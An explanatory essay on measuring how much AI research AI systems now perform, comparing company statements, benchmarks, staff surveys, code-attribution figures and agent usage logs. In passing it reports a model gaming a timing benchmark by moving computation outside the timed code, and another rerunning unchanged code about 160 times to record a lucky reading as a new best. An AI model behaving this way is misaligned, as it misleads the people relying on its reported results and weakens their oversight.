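# Internal records as evidence of research done by AI systems

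## Why would internal records be better evidence than a company's statements?

Companies that develop large AI models now use those models in their own research and engineering. The automation of AI research covers any use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. It matters to people outside the companies because a model that helps build a better model could make later models arrive sooner, and because people may find it harder to oversee a research process in which machines do most of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), discusses both concerns and adds that automation could also have the opposite effects, for instance if researchers spend the time they save on closer oversight.

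Outsiders learn how much research AI systems do mostly from what the companies say. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an essay called *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. It wrote that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Later that year it added an index of how much of its research Claude leads. Readers have only the company's word for these claims. The company also has internal telemetry, which is the job logs, usage logs and code history that its systems produce automatically as people and machines work. Whether these records would be better evidence than the company's statements depends on what research work consists of and which parts of it are recorded.

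### The steps of AI research and the records they leave

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. She has to decide that the idea is worth the computing time, write code to reorder the data, launch a training run on a cluster of chips, watch it for crashes, and compare the result with a run in the old order. Chan and colleagues describe the process similarly, but they count coding as part of designing the experiment. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. It can take over all or part of any of these activities.

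| Step | What it involves | What the company's systems keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Proposing hypotheses, deciding which ones get computing time | Little, apart from chat and agent transcripts and planning documents |
| Writing code | Implementing the experiment, fixing bugs, preparing data | Code history, with the author, date and reviewer of each change |
| Running experiments | Launching jobs, watching for failures, restarting | Job logs, with the account that launched the job, the chips, the hours and the outcome |
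| Analysing results | Plotting, comparing runs, deciding what to believe | Notebooks and agent transcripts, though often not the reasoning behind the verdict |

Internal records document the work of research engineers in much more detail than that of research scientists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the two jobs. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and allocate computing resources, while engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and find efficiency gains. Anthropic says the remaining gap between Claude and skilled humans is in judgement, above all in choosing goals. A telemetry-based estimate of the share of research done by AI will therefore tend to give most weight to the activities that AI systems have taken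 over first.

### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Economists have a theory of when to believe an interested party. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what became known as cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. In their model, a sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, and would like the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth. The receiver knows about this bias and allows for it.

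Suppose the true share of a company's research that AI carries out is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the company always wants readers to believe a figure ten points too high. Readers can't rely on exact figures, because the company would add ten points if they believed it, and add more if they learned to subtract ten. But the company can credibly say "low" when the share is below 30% and "high" when it is above. Readers will take these words to mean about 15% and about 65%, the middles of the two ranges. At exactly 30%, the company would like readers to believe 40%, which is halfway between those two readings, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 30% it does better by saying "low", and above 30% by saying "high". With a ten-point bias, no more detailed set of statements would remain credible. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers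 could learn nothing from its statements.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the opposite case, in which the sender may keep silent but cannot lie, because the receiver can check whatever the sender discloses. Information that can be checked this way is called hard evidence. Suppose AI systems do 20%, 50% and 80% of the research at three companies, each of which wants to look highly automated and can open its logs to inspection at no cost. If all three keep silent, outsiders will guess 50% for each. The company at 80% therefore gains by opening its logs. Outsiders then guess an average of 35% for the other two, so the company at 50% opens its logs as well. Outsiders can then infer that the last company is at 20%, so they learn all three shares even though disclosure was voluntary.

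The argument holds only if outsiders know which way a company would like to mislead them and disclosure is free. Neither condition clearly holds for AI companies. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment, which gives it a motive to exaggerate. Chan and colleagues note that fear of government intervention is a motive to understate. Disclosure also has a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a company's silence that little automation is going on.

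Internal records could become hard evidence if outsiders could inspect them. Systems write them at the time of the work and for other purposes, such as billing and debugging. The records also overlap, so a real training run should show up in the job log, the code history and the power bill. Someone who wanted to invent a run would have to make all of these agree, but could claim one in an essay without forging any records. A percentage that a company computes from its logs and publishes is still only the company's word if readers can't see the logs.

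### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, a common one for programming, gives a model an open-source codebase and a bug report and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. Outsiders can repeat such tests, which makes the scores much stronger evidence than a company's account of its own work. But the scores measure what a model can do under test conditions, not which tasks people at the company gave it or what became of the results. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan and colleagues add that real research has vaguer goals and takes longer than test tasks, and that the training data may include test tasks taken from public sources.

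A model can score very well on research tasks and still be far from able to replace researchers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on tests of the model, includes AI research tasks with score thresholds set by how many hours a skilled person would need to reach them. The model passed the four-hour and eight-hour thresholds on every task. When asked to speed up code that trains a language model, it made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers. It called this a qualitative judgement based on daily use of the model, and wrote that the tasks no longer provided evidence of a shortfall. A model can also game such tests by changing a figure without changing what it is meant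 to measure. In the speedup task, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded trials that failed validation from the scores, but a less careful tester might not have noticed the problem.

### What staff surveys measure

If test scores cannot show what happened inside a company, one can ask its employees. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic found the overall picture plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition in the question or the biases in such an estimate.

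A productivity figure depends heavily on how productivity is defined. The system card for Mythos Preview gave a fourfold figure, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that was supposed to mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which every technical employee could do four hours of work for each hour on the clock. That is a far stronger claim than "I finish my usual coding tasks four times faster", and a respondent could have meant either.

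Surveys can also produce estimates that are too low. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to automating research. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had seen the survey questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The most important question asked whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tooling. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% or 45% would have given the same answer. Based on its own experiments with programmers, METR also doubted that people can judge well how AI affects their work.

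METR classed its other objections to the survey as minor. Sixteen is a small number. The survey's title and opening line announced that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a particular safety level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk; Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others, and one of them never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries. It rated two objections to the wider argument as significant: Anthropic had made no explicit case for treating AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, and AI could speed up progress dramatically without automating research in full. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion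 all the same, on other grounds: its own evaluations, and the lack of credible reports, months after the model's release, that it was automating any dangerous field of research. (Anthropic held a general right to veto the publication of the review, which makes the criticism in it rather more convincing than the agreement.)

Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 employees for Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened the time before, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

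### The developer trial of 2025 and its sequel

METR's doubts about self-assessment go back to a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the equivalent of a coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of that spring. The quantity of interest was the relative change in completion time,

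$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

so that a negative value means AI saved time. Beforehand the programmers predicted a value of −24%. Afterwards they believed it had been −20%. The estimate from the trial was +19%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have felt that they finished in 48 minutes when they had in fact needed about 71. Experts in economics and machine learning, whom the researchers also asked for forecasts, had expected AI to cut the time by 39% and 38%.

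This result is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with later tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time was −18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR also regards the data as unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably those where AI helps most. Others let agents run on one task while they worked on another, and could no longer say how long either had taken. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers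 up more in early 2026 than a year before.

The gap between what programmers felt and what the first trial measured has held up better than the trial's headline number, but it does not discredit every self-report. The trial's completion times were themselves self-reported, though many programmers also recorded their screens. People seem able to say how long a task took. The programmers were bad at estimating how long the same task would have taken without AI, because nobody had observed the answer. Telemetry helps only with the first question, since a job log records the runs that took place and not the runs people would have made without agents.

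### The GovAI metrics

Chan and colleagues offer the fullest list of alternatives to benchmarks and polls. They propose fourteen metrics, sorted into four groups by how the figures are obtained.

| Group | Source of the figures | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests on AI systems | Performance on AI research tasks; the same compared with humans and human–AI teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given performance |
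| Survey | Questions to staff | AI use and productivity gains; the role of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | Monitoring of ongoing work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated output; incidents in which AI systems subverted the work |
| Organisational | Structure, budgets and policies | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; distribution of computation across activities; computing costs as a share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

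Several of the fourteen metrics track whether people can still oversee AI's work rather than how much of it AI does, since the paper is as much about control as about speed. The metrics that resemble telemetry are in the operational and organisational groups. The most relevant is the distribution of computation, which would show, among other things, how much computation a company uses for inference (running trained models to produce output) for its own coding and research agents. This figure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. The list omits the share of merged code that AI wrote, which is the number companies quote most readily. It includes code only as something to check for defects or as a rough sign of an individual researcher's performance.

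The paper also rates how sensitive each metric is for the company that would publish it. It rates benchmark results and staff surveys low but the distribution of computation high, because that reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Companies therefore have the least to lose by publishing the evidence with the weaknesses described above, which may be one reason there is so much of it.

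### Three tests for a record

Chan and colleagues recommend reading their metrics in combination, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. Before combining anything, it helps to put the same questions to each record separately:

1. Is the record true? Did the event happen, at the time and in the way that the entry states?
2. Does it measure research work, or some activity that merely accompanies research?
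3. Does that work speed up progress, so that better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would?

A record can pass the first test and fail the second, as one case in the system card for Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked the model to make a program run faster. At the end of the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. The model's notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a reading of 7.473, roughly two standard deviations lower, as a new best. If the noise is normally distributed, about one reading in 44 will fall that far below the average by chance, so 160 runs of unchanged code should produce three or four.

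A job log's entry for one of those runs would list the name "finalgrind", the agent's account, the start and end times, and the status "completed". Every field is correct, and an auditor with full access to the cluster would confirm all of it. Yet the run tested no idea and changed no code. A company that counted its AI-run experiments, meaning those that an agent set up, launched or monitored, would have added some 160 to its total that day without anyone lying. Human researchers rerun things too, and repeated measurement is good practice for estimating noise. The purpose of these runs disqualifies them, and an auditor could find that purpose in the model's notes but not in the log.

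Logs don't contain enough information to meet the third test. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher with whom some of his colleagues disagree, tries to estimate the increase in a researcher's total effective output from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. To do so, he has to assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and choose an economic model of how coding combines with the rest of the job. On those assumptions, he estimates that coding agents alone multiply output by more than two. This factor measures output per researcher, which Anthropic explicitly distinguishes from the pace of progress. Because returns to research effort diminish, the company expects that doubling the rate at which AI advances would take far more than a doubling of headcount or hourly productivity, with other factors constant.

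## What does the share of merged code written by AI show?

A company's code history lists every merged change, meaning every edit accepted into the shared codebase, and the account that submitted it. If an engineer asks an agent to write a function and submits the result under her own name, she is listed as the author. *Agent Trace* (2026), a note by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks on a new labelling standard, makes this point about "git blame", the usual command for tracing where a line came from. The command shows that someone changed the line, but not whether that was a human, an AI system or both. To publish AI's share of its code, a company has to combine the code history with a second record, and the resulting figure depends a good deal on how it combines them.

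### How a line comes to count as AI-written

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, comes with a dashboard that estimates how much of a customer's merged code the agent wrote. Anthropic documents the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent edits a file, and a session log keeps the lines it wrote.
2. The developer tests and perhaps alters the code, then saves it in one or more commits, which are snapshots of the codebase with an author and a date.
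3. She opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits, and her colleagues approve it.
4. After the merge, a program takes every line that the pull request added and looks for sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to two days after it.
5. The program ignores differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, and compares the merged lines with the agent's output. Lines that match count as AI-assisted. A pull request with at least one such line gets the label "claude-code-assisted".

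The program skips empty lines, lines of three characters or fewer, and files that other tools generate automatically, such as lists of software dependencies. It doesn't attribute code to the agent if a developer has rewritten more than 20% of it. Anthropic calls the results a deliberate underestimate. That seems right for the count of lines, because most of the likely errors would lower the agent's total. The count of pull requests is much less strict, since a pull request that changes 500 lines is included even if only one of them matches.

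The program does not check a line again after the merge, so if a colleague deletes the function a week later, its lines still count toward the agent's total.

Session logs can also be wrong even if no one has tampered with them. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced corrections to two errors. The command-line version of GitHub's assistant, Copilot, had always reported zero suggested lines, which was an undercount, and older versions could overcount by recording the same edit twice.

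### What editing and combining do to the record

A tool can record who wrote each line as it is written, instead of matching lines afterwards. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, proposes a common format for this in *Agent Trace* (2026). Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists the infrastructure company Cloudflare and Google's coding agent Jules among the proposal's supporters. For each range of lines, the record can give the contributor as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", along with the model and a link to the conversation that produced the code. It can also hold a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so that a block of code can be recognised after it moves. To find out who wrote line 50, one looks up the revision that last changed it, opens that revision's trace, and finds the range that contains the line.

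Suppose an agent writes a function of 40 lines and a developer then renames a variable that appears in 15 of them. The code history now attributes those 15 lines to her revision. The trace can mark them as mixed, but someone still has to decide how to count mixed lines. The agent's share of the function is 100% if they count as AI-written, 63% if they count as human, and 81% if they count as half of each. These figures would be the same whether she dictated the algorithm step by step or the agent came up with it alone.

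Traces can also lose their link to the code when teams rewrite commits before merging them. Many teams combine the commits in a pull request into one (squashing) or replay them on top of a newer version of the codebase (rebasing). Either way, the work gets a new revision number, and a trace filed under the old number no longer points to anything in the main history unless a tool carries it over. Cursor leaves the handling of rebases and merges to whoever implements the format and expects implementations to differ, so two companies could adopt the same standard and lose different amounts of information. The format also doesn't require a signature, so anyone who can write to the trace files can change a label later.

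Cursor holds that when an agent writes a script that generates code, the generated code should count as the agent's. An agent that writes a ten-line script producing 5,000 lines of configuration would get credit for all 5,000, though Anthropic's dashboard might exclude the same file as auto-generated.

People outside a company usually have no session logs and must rely on labels and similar traces in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched for these traces in the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traceable use of AI to write code. The detection methods had matched nothing in early 2024, which suggests few false alarms, so the true share is probably higher than 17%. Public records don't show how much higher, because some developers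 may use AI without leaving a label. Public repositories may also differ from the private ones in which a company trains its models.

### The figures from Anthropic and Google

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the later figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It regards the measure as conservative because its attribution method has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no human wrote. Anthropic tries to exclude auto-generated files from its customer dashboard, so the internal count apparently follows somewhat different rules.

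The second reason could make a large difference. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, people wrote 10 and build tools generated 10. Claude wrote 80% of all the lines, but 89% of those written by either Claude or a person.

According to the same footnote, Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated a share of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put that estimate in its headline and the measured figure further down. The measured figure of 80% is better evidence than the estimate, but it could be accurate and still show little about research. Much of an AI researcher's code is written to run one experiment and never reaches production, while production code includes work unrelated to research, such as changes to a website's billing page.

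According to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024 (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). By his figures, the share was 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026 (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). Pichai described the 75% as code that engineers had approved, but that description doesn't specify whether Google counts lines or characters, or what total it divides by.

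*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact figure for one Google tool, code completion, which suggests how to continue the code at the cursor. Google's engineers divided the characters that developers accepted from AI suggestions by all the characters that developers accepted, typed or pasted, leaving out very long pastes. Over four weeks in March 2025, the share was 28.7%. Without pasted text in the denominator, it was 70.6%. The two results imply that out of every 100 characters, developers accepted about 29, typed 12 and pasted 59. Google has used both versions, since Google Research's earlier *AI in software engineering at Google* left out copied text.

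| Figure | Date | What counts as AI's work | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% | May 2026 | Lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | All lines merged to production |
| Anthropic, 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, cited in June 2026 | Code by Claude, including scripts and experiments | All code in this wider sense |
| Google, 75% | April 2026 | "AI-generated" code that engineers approved | New code, unit unstated |
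| Google, 28.7% | March 2025 | Characters accepted from AI suggestions | Accepted, typed and pasted characters |
| Google, 70.6% | March 2025 | Characters accepted from AI suggestions | Accepted and typed characters |

The choice about pasted text alone moved Google's share by 42 points, far more than the gap between the two companies, so this table doesn't show that Anthropic had automated slightly more of its programming than Google by spring 2026. A rise within one company's series is better evidence, if the company kept its definition the same. Google may have had to change its definition, because counting characters typed and accepted in an editor suits autocompletion much better than it suits agents that write whole files.

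### The eightfold increase

Anthropic's other code figure, the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, measures volume. Anthropic compares it with 2024 in the body of its essay but with 2021–2025 in the opening. The footnote to the figure in the body is about the strain the surge in code puts on GitHub, and doesn't define either comparison.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline, because lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. Kwa puts them at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and then 8 times. If the four quarters of 2025 stood at 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 times the 2024 level (only the last number comes from Kwa), the average would be 1.8 for 2025 and 1.16 for 2021–2025. Eight times the 2024 level would then be only 6.9 times the 2021–2025 average. If half of all the engineers' working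 days in those five years fell in 2025, because the company was growing, the baseline would be 1.4 and the increase 5.7-fold. Kwa uses 2021–2024 as the baseline, which gives the same result as 2024 alone.

The average also depends on who is counted as an engineer. Anthropic divides by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who has authored a change in the past twelve months. Kwa points out that the average would fall if sales staff began to submit small fixes with Claude's help, because they would be counted too. It would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding.

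Taken together, Anthropic's two figures suggest that engineers merge more code not attributed to Claude than they did in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them written without Claude, and 800 a day by the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the remaining 160 lines exceed her whole daily output in 2024. The remainder is smaller than 100 lines only if Claude's share is above 87.5%. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than they did two years earlier, and Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any for about five months. More likely, the remainder consists largely of auto-generated files and of lines by Claude that the attribution method missed. The two figures may also cover different sets of code.

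Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. One reason may be that AI systems write more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. With AI allowed, they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task (a 95% confidence interval). Dividing the eightfold increase by his rough central value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth in 2026, since AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models do not seem much wordier.

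Kwa also considers code that works but hardly matters. METR staff, for instance, have generated a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, which they would not have written by hand. After weighing these problems, he gives a central estimate that coding agents multiply a researcher's total output by about 2.5.

### How a high share fits with a modest speed-up

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority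 of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one also counts scripts that people run once and throw away. These estimates are based on public statements and private conversations with employees rather than on telemetry, and Anthropic's own figure has since superseded them.

Redwood Research's discussion of what should count has held up better than its numbers. Redwood Research counts code merged into a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. It excludes code that models write during training, and synthetic data, which models produce to train other models. These exclusions matter more at an AI company than elsewhere, because a model that is learning to program writes a lot of code that nobody intends to use. Redwood Research counts training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, if an agent develops them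 as an employee might have done, but environments that AI systems generate automatically are more like synthetic data.

Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of merged code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of very low value. Suppose an engineer merges 100 lines a week that she writes by hand. She then also has an agent write 900 lines a week of tools for browsing experiment results, which she would not have built otherwise. AI now writes 90% of her merged code, and she merges ten times as many lines. If the tools save her four hours in a 40-hour week, she gets through her old work about 11% faster. Redwood Research adds that employees may use AI as much as possible to get better at using it or to test the company's own product, which raises the share without saving any time.

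A reader of the post objected that, because good companies hold merged code to a standard, a speed-up of less than twofold when AI wrote 90% of it would mean that quality had fallen sharply, and anything less than fourfold would be surprising. But the 900 lines in the example can be flawless and still matter little. Also, if coding takes half of an engineer's time, an agent that did all of it instantly would only double how fast she could do the same mix of work. However, Redwood Research's figure was a guess, and Kwa's higher estimate concerns newer models.

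### When the count becomes a target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the code history and AI usage logs of an entire company, a mid-sized maker of business software. Outsiders rarely get such records. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The share of pull requests with the company's "created-by-ai" label rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

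Since the whole company was changing at once, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began to use AI, and allowed for the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. In the basic model, taking up AI raised output by about 42% on average, but two alternative methods gave only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. So a company can label 90% of its changes as AI-written while its developers merge at most about twice as many changes as they would without AI,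 much as Redwood Research argued.

A count that employees know to be a target invites gaming. The general principle is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. He and colleagues made four checks for it:

- Output barely moved when the company announced the target. It rose when each developer started to use AI, and went on rising for months.
- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it.
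- New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, though this check relies on titles, which AI tools often write.
- Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

This is fairly good evidence that developers did not simply game the count. He and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how valuable the extra code is. It also doesn't show whether that code turns into finished products.

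The company hit its target, but merged pull requests no longer represented the same amount of human scrutiny. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed flat. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and reversals reflect only the mistakes that someone notices quickly.

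Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for lines of code, but the share of code written by AI can still become a target. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Meta was aiming for a share similar to Google's by the middle of the year. A share is easier to raise than a volume, because staff can raise it without producing anything extra, by giving agents work they could have done just as quickly themselves.

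### Ways to move the share

The share of merged code written by AI can rise or fall while the work stays the same, and most ways of changing it don't require falsifying any records.

| Practice | Effect on AI's share | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Generated files | Rises if the output of an agent's script counts as the agent's; falls if such files stay in the total and count for nobody | File types and folders |
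| Verbose code | Rises by lines, but not by number of changes | Lines per comparable task |
| Split changes | Rises by number of changes if developers split only the agent's work; no effect by lines | Size of changes over time |
| Throwaway scripts | Rises if the company includes them, as agents write many of them | Whether anyone ran the script again |
| Default labels | Rises if a tool labels every change that it touched; falls if staff switch the label off | Labels compared with session logs |
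| Retyping | Falls if a developer rewrites the agent's code, or copies it by hand from a chat window | Chat logs, if the company keeps them |
| Late merging | Falls under a 21-day rule like that of Anthropic's dashboard if the merge comes later | Dates of sessions and merges |

A company that wants to look advanced would include scripts and count any change with at least one AI-written line, while one that fears regulation would count only exact matches in production code. An outsider could discover which rules a company had applied by examining a random sample of its merged changes, but not from the percentage alone.

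### One month, three shares

Even with perfect records and no gaming, the share depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a research team merges the following work in a month. The hours are estimates of how long skilled people would have needed without AI.

| Work | Author | Changes | Lines | Estimated human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboards and test files | Agent | 10 | 15,000 | 50 |
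| Small bug fixes | Agent | 40 | 2,000 | 70 |
| Data processing | People | 45 | 2,500 | 130 |
| Core training code | People | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Total | | 100 | 20,000 | 400 |

The agent wrote 17,000 of the 20,000 lines, or 85%. It wrote 50 of the 100 changes, or 50%, and did work worth 120 of the 400 hours, or 30%. All three shares are correct. If the team had split each dashboard change into five, the agent's share of changes would have been 64%, and the other two shares would have stayed the same. If the team had excluded the dashboards and tests as throwaway work, the agent's share of lines would have dropped from 85% to 40%.

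Estimated hours give the 500 difficult lines of training code more weight than the 15,000 easy ones, which makes them seem the fairest unit, but someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's trial were bad at guessing this. The estimate can also become far too high when agents do work that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years, or 8,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year, but no team would have spent that long on them. If the team in the example had merged those fixes in the same month, the agent's share by hours would have risen from 30% to 97%.

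## What do records of agent use show?

Much of what an agent does for a researcher never reaches the code history. It may monitor a training run, trace a crash to a faulty chip, or write scripts that nobody keeps. Usage logs cover this work too, because the servers that run the model record every request. The logs are therefore a more complete record of what agents did than merged code, but a logged request is further than a merged change from anything a researcher would recognise as a result.

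### What a usage log holds

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why her training run keeps crashing. The agent's software sends her question to the model, which replies with some reasoning and a command, such as one to search the error messages. A program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent reports an answer or the researcher steps in. A company can record the commands (known as tool calls), the time of each event, and how many tokens the model read and wrote in each cycle. Tokens are small pieces of text, each about three quarters of a word according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

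| Unit | What it measures | What can change it while the work stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model read and wrote | Longer reasoning, longer prompts, rereading |
| Running time | Hours for which agents were active | Waiting for other programs, faster or slower chips |
| Tool calls | Actions such as a search or a file edit | Many small commands instead of one large one, retries |
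| Agents at once | Work running in parallel | Duplicates, helpers that an agent starts itself |
| Human interruptions | Times a person stepped in | Whether anyone was watching |

Token counts can grow much faster than the work because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a session of 100 steps produces a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads about 5 million in total. Two sessions of 50 steps would need about half as many. Counting only the tokens the model writes avoids this problem. OpenAI (2026) did so when it compared its departments, and found that median use in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

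Tool calls vary even more in importance, since one call may list the files in a folder and the next may launch a training run on thousands of chips. Anthropic has used tool calls to compare industries. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that software engineering made up nearly half of all agent tool calls through Anthropic's public API, which outside programs use to access its models.

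A fall in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows the field better. Interruptions may therefore fall because the researcher gives better instructions rather than because the agent has improved. They may also fall because the researcher is away.

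### OpenAI's dollars and workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than the humans worked.

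Those 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. A single agent that never stopped would log 24 hours a day, so the figure may not mean three extra colleagues for every researcher. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wondered whether the threefold figure is just an AI system working around the clock while a human works eight hours. If the total includes agents that ran over the weekend, the average is about three quarters of one agent running without a break, because five days at 24.8 hours make 124 of the 168 hours in a week.

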